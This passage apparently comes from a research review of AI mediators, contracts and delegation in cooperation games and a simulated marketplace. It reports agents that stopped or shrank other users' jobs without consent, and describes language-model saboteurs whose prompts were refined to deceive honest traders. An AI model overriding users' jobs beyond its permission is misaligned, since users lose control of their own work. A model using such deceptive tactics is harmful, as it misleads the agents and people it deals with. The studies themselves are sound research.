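Researchers derived or trained most of the mediators described so far. Tewolde and colleagues instead had language models design mediators, vote on which one to use and decide whether to delegate to it. The team knew of no earlier attempt at mediation with language models.

### How CoopEval works

CoopEval tests six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They played each game in every combination, including against copies of themselves, and repeated each combination three times. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points, used neutral labels for the actions and left out the games' names. Gemini still identified one game as the prisoner's dilemma in a response reproduced in the paper.

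Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public good game with a multiplier of 1.5. The third, the traveller's dilemma, has two players who each name 2, 3, 4 or 5. If they name the same number, each gets that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. The best reply to 5 is 4, the best reply to 4 is 3, and the best reply to 3 is 2, so two careful players end up with 2 points each when they could have had 5.

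In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to share the returns without seeing the first's choice. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the first invests and the second keeps the returns, the first gets nothing and the second gets 20. If the first does not invest, the first gets 6 and the second gets 2 when the second chooses to share, and each gets 4 when it does not.

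Mediation adds three steps to a game:

1. Each model proposes a mediator by listing the action it would play for one delegator, for two and, in the public good game, for three.
2. Each model sees all the proposals and approves as many as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. Each model sees the winning mediator and chooses between delegating and the game's ordinary actions. It may divide its choice by percentages, such as 70% delegate and 30% defect.

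Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with three other ways to support cooperation. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players meet new partners each round and see a record of past play. Contracts set payments between players for particular actions, and take effect only if everyone signs.

The table puts the average payoffs on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public good game, the score equals the share of players who ended up cooperating.

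| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public good | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, longer record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| **Reputation, shorter record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
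| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, mediation, contracts, repetition and the longer reputation record can all sustain full cooperation in these games, so the differences come from how well the models used them. In the trust game, the two players' total is 20 whenever the first invests, even if the second keeps everything, so a score of 0.81 means that 81% of first players invested. The score does not measure how often the second player shared.

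### Designing mediators and voting on them

A model might propose a bad mediator. One of the prompts that Tewolde and colleagues print contains a mediator that cooperates even when only one player delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector could exploit this mediator.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made full delegation a Nash equilibrium that led to cooperation. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public good game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these games, Qwen's often failed in the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public good game.

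In the public good game, a mediator that still contributes when only two players delegate invites free-riding, because a player who leaves gets 2 instead of 1.5. In the traveller's dilemma, more than one policy works. If the mediator names 5 when both players delegate, it can name 2, 3 or 4 when only one does, because a player who leaves can then get no more than the 5 they would get by delegating.

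In the trust game, even the best mediator of this kind cannot make delegating the safest choice in every case. When the second player acts for itself, the first wants the mediator to invest only if the second will share the returns. But the mediator sees only how many players have delegated, so it must do the same thing whether or not the second player shares. Models therefore had to predict whether the other player would delegate, which they did not have to do with a good mediator in the prisoner's dilemma.

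Bad proposals do little harm if voters recognise a good one. If GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 always proposed a faulty mediator for the public good game and the other four models never did, all three proposals would be faulty in only 1 of 27 groups. In most games, at least one mediator won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, but the public good game was an exception.

People also find it hard to design rules for other players. Young (2023) describes an experiment in which people designed advisers for small games between computer players that followed advice only when doing so served their own interests. Most people found the best adviser for two simple games of matching and coordination, but only a minority did so for the prisoner's dilemma and two versions of Chicken. Young's prisoner's dilemma task differs from CoopEval's because an adviser cannot make cooperation stable in Young's version,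 so the results do not show that language models are better designers than people.

### Why some models did not delegate

Even with a good mediator, GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate consistently. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the dominant choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.24 on average and Qwen scored 0.58, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87.

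Unreliable players do more damage in larger groups. If GPT-4o and Qwen never delegated and the other models always did, everyone would delegate in 44% of two-player games but only 30% of three-player games. When the mediator contributes only if every player delegates, a single player who doesn't leaves everyone with the payoff from defection. This helps explain why mediation scored 0.83 in the prisoner's dilemma and only 0.47 in the public good game.

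The models also had less opportunity to correct mistakes than Ivanov and colleagues' trained agents, which learned over many rounds whether delegating benefited them. In CoopEval, a model had to work this out from a written description of a game it would play once.

### Why contracts did better at first

Contracts scored 0.11 higher than mediation on average, and nearly all of this difference came from the public good game. In the other three games, the two methods were within 0.05 of each other, and mediation scored slightly higher in the trust game.

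A contract for the public good game can require any player who keeps its unit to give 1 point to the other two, split between them. Without the contract, a player loses half a point by contributing, so once everyone has signed, contributing is better by half a point whatever the others do. If one player still makes a mistake, the other two have no reason to stop contributing. Of the contracts that models proposed for this game, 94% made cooperation at least weakly dominant. Players also accepted the winning contract more often than they delegated to the winning mediator.

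However, contracts can leave individual players worse off because they move points between players. Claude averaged 0.56 under contracts and 0.86 under mediation. In the public good game, it averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes, although this result varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the common scale, more than its payoff from full cooperation, so part of its gain came from other players.

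Weaker models also struggled with contracts in the stag hunt, a fifth game the researchers used as a check. It poses no dilemma, because a player does best to cooperate if the other does too. Mediation raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 4.71 out of 5, while contracts raised it only to 4.33 and did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

### What happens after selection

When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to better-performing models, mediation and contracts both reached about 1.00. The simulation starts with equal numbers of all six models. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more against the current population gain a larger share of it. If one model earns half a point less than another, the ratio of its share to the other's falls by about 5% per step, which shrinks the ratio by a factor of about 150 after 100 steps.

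Mediation improves because models that delegate poorly become rare, not because any model learns. Against the final population, GPT-4o would score only 0.25 and Qwen 0.61. These two caused most of mediation's early disadvantage, so contracts lose their lead when the two models disappear. Without any mechanism, selection makes results worse, because GPT-4o is the only model that often cooperates and it dies out when the others exploit it.

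A score of 1.00 therefore describes a market in which principals can compare agents and replace bad ones. A principal who makes one important decision with a poor agent would not benefit from this process, and neither would the others in that game.

Reputation did badly even though it gave the models more information. The models cooperated less often with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that it may be easier for models to decide whether to delegate to a stated rule than to interpret a long record of other players' behaviour. Tewolde also cautions that CoopEval compares particular versions of each mechanism. Mediation might do worse without the vote that settles on a single mediator, and reputation might do better if players first agreed on what counts as good behaviour.

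The experiment also avoids many problems that real mediators face. Every model had access to all the payoffs, so none could misreport its preferences. The mediator always followed its published rule, and its owner had no interests of its own. The games had at most four actions and three players, so a model could check every possible outcome, which would be impossible in most business negotiations.

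### Mediation in a simulated marketplace

Ng and Shen's marketplace is more complicated, and its 18 agents meet repeatedly. Each agent makes one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two. Agents trade with seven to nine neighbours, can send messages and keep records of past partners. An agent can defect by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. All the agents use DeepSeek-V3 and are instructed to pursue only their own gain.

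Before trading starts, the agents propose mediators and vote on them, as in CoopEval. Each mediator has one rule for when both sides delegate a trade and another for when only one does. If both delegate, neither can defect. The paper does not include the winning rule for trades that only one side delegates, but in the example in the agents' instructions, the mediator cancels the trade. According to the voting instructions, cancelling prevents exploitation but may discourage agents from delegating.

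Cancelling a trade protects the lone delegator's goods, but it can stop two honest agents from trading. Suppose an agent offers a unit of its own good, which it cannot use, for a unit worth 3. It gets the 3 only if both agents delegate, or if both trade directly and the partner delivers. Leaving aside the chance to offer the same unit again, delegating is better only if the partner is more likely to delegate than to trade honestly without the mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, delegating is never worse than defecting.

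The mediator handled 57.8% of all trades. Agents carried out the rest directly, and Ng and Shen report no defections in those trades. They suggest that the option of mediation deterred defectors. Agents may instead have delegated the trades they trusted least, since their instructions told them to delegate when a partner had a history of defection. The instructions also called delegation the "strongest tool against defection", so the 57.8% is not a neutral measure of how willing agents are to delegate.

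Ng and Shen added 4 saboteurs after 50 rounds, 4 more after 100 and 8 more after 150. The saboteurs followed a fixed program and always defected. The table shows the average utility of an honest agent under each of the eight arrangements.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| **Freedom to change trading partners** | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
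| **Automatic regulator with fines** | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| **Communication only** | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation scores** | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| **Complaints to an adjudicator** | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| **Paying to punish others** | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market worked reasonably well without a mediator because agents could remember and avoid bad partners. Mediation improved on this by 13% in the first 50 rounds and by 44% in the last 50, when many agents were dishonest. It also produced more inequality than the automatic regulator, with a Gini coefficient (0 means complete equality) of 0.22 compared with 0.07.

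Contracts had the best average score in CoopEval, but here they did worse than communication alone. Agents had to propose and sign a separate contract for each trade, whereas CoopEval's players voted on one contract for the whole game. The market completed only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 8,330 under mediation and 12,563 with communication alone. Agents also breached 21% of the contracts that came due. The advantage of contracts in CoopEval may therefore depend on how easy they were to arrange.

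Ng and Shen then replaced the fixed saboteurs with language-model agents and rewrote their instructions six times to find a stronger attack. The strongest version reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%, to 1,350. These saboteurs cited real trades but invented bad motives for them, which honest agents could not check. They also made offers they did not intend to honour. Between rounds 51 and 100, honest agents' trades with each other fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

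Saboteurs in the strongest attack were also told to vote for mediators that would not cancel a lone delegator's trade, but the vote took place in the first round, 50 rounds before they arrived. The experiment therefore does not show whether a hostile group could take over the choice of mediator. Such a takeover may be a more serious threat than misleading messages.

Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once. The first version of the language-model saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14%, although they were instructed to do harm. Ng and Shen think these saboteurs accidentally made trading easier, but the result could also reflect chance. Mediation's lead over the second-best arrangement was 15%, so more runs are needed to confirm that it ranks first.

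### Results from other and newer models

How much a mediator can add depends on how models behave without one, which varies between experiments. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested groups of identical models in which each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens. Without a manager or any communication, Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o agents 99.7%, Grok agents 16% and Qwen agents 0%. Claude agents counted as fully cooperative even though they contributed an average of only 10 tokens. CoopEval's finding that recent models almost always defect may therefore not apply to games with different rules or instructions.

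CoopEval tested models from 2024 and 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun of its mediation experiment on newer models. Paliskara and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but they assigned users to a coordinator instead of letting them choose one. In one of their settings, four users each wanted a code change tested and merged before a deadline, and there was not enough time for all four changes. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 92% of the best possible value and separate agents achieved 81%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 93% and 78%.

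They also tried adding a leader to teams of separate Claude agents that shared a computing budget. In some teams only the leader could change jobs, and in others the leader could only give advice. At every team size, both kinds of team did better than teams without a leader. In teams of four and eight, those with leaders told to rank jobs by value also did better than a single coordinator. Advice may have been enough because the agents had ordinary requests from users instead of instructions to maximise their own points. In CoopEval's games, an agent told to maximise its points would have had no reason to follow advice to cooperate.

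Stronger models may still override other principals' choices. In the shared-budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high total does not show that every user kept control of their own work.

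### People who delegate to a mediator or to their own agents

Most experiments with people test separate agents, but laboratory experiments have also tested a mediator through which people make conditional commitments to a public good. When the available commitments made full cooperation stable, even against several members leaving together, almost every group used them and contributions stayed high. People used the commitments much less, and cooperation fell, when the commitments allowed only inefficient outcomes. These results support the theory of shared mediators, although participants chose from a fixed set of commitments rather than delegating a broad decision to an AI system.

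Separate agents can also help a group by committing each person to a plan. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), some participants had to choose one of five agents to play for them and could not intervene afterwards. The agents, identified only by letters, ranged from one that never contributed to one that always contributed the maximum. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that groups succeeded significantly more often when people selected or programmed such agents. No algorithm acted for the whole group, so the improvement came from each person's commitment rather than shared control.

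A later paper, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), reported a less favourable result. Its experiment put 460 people into groups of four. Each person started with 40 coins, and each group had ten rounds to contribute a total of 80. If a group fell short, its members had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left. People would keep 20 coins for certain if everyone contributed 20, and 20 on average if no one contributed, so they had no strong financial reason to prefer meeting the target.

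The researchers assigned some groups to play for themselves and others to program an agent for each member. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, groups with agents contributed more, but they did not reach the target significantly more often. Groups with agents raised an average of about 92 coins in the first game, 12 more than the target. After people reprogrammed their agents for a second game, the average was about 80, equal to the target, but some groups still missed it.

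When players could also contribute 1 or 3 coins, 91% of the groups without agents reached the target, a significantly higher share than among groups with agents. Terrucha and colleagues attribute many of the failures to small errors in the agents' programs, which people could not correct during the game. The experiment did not include a shared mediator, which could have avoided these errors by contributing 2 coins for each person in every round, for a total of exactly 80.

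People who can choose whether to delegate may do so for selfish reasons. RC Trust's *when cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes early results from an experiment that Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis designed for 3,200 participants. People could play for themselves or use an AI agent whose rules, goals, training data or prompt they controlled. Delegating reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games, but increased generosity in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much to give another. In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves.

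Each of these agents served one person, so delegating did not require anyone else's cooperation. With a good shared mediator, cooperating would often be the most profitable choice, and the same attention to payoffs could encourage people to join. It could also lead them to leave after a few rounds in which the mediator achieved little because others had stayed out.

Delegating to an AI system can also change how other people treat the person who delegates. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner. They did not react this way when they were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI, and many delegated their own decisions to ChatGPT. If people respond to a shared mediator in the same way, those who delegate to it could lose some cooperation from those who don't. The effect among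 people who delegate might be smaller, because the mediator would be making decisions for all of them.

A related question is how much control people should keep when they bargain with AI help. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI systems that advised people in a negotiation between several parties, coached them or acted as their delegates. It reports an advantage for delegates and examines whether people lose some of the benefit of advice when they change or reject the AI's proposals. Again, the AI systems helped individuals, and no mediator acted for everyone who delegated.

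People may not want to delegate even when delegating gives better results. In the collective-risk experiments that *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reviews, some participants gained much more than others, and most said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. The review suggests that the unequal gains may explain this preference.
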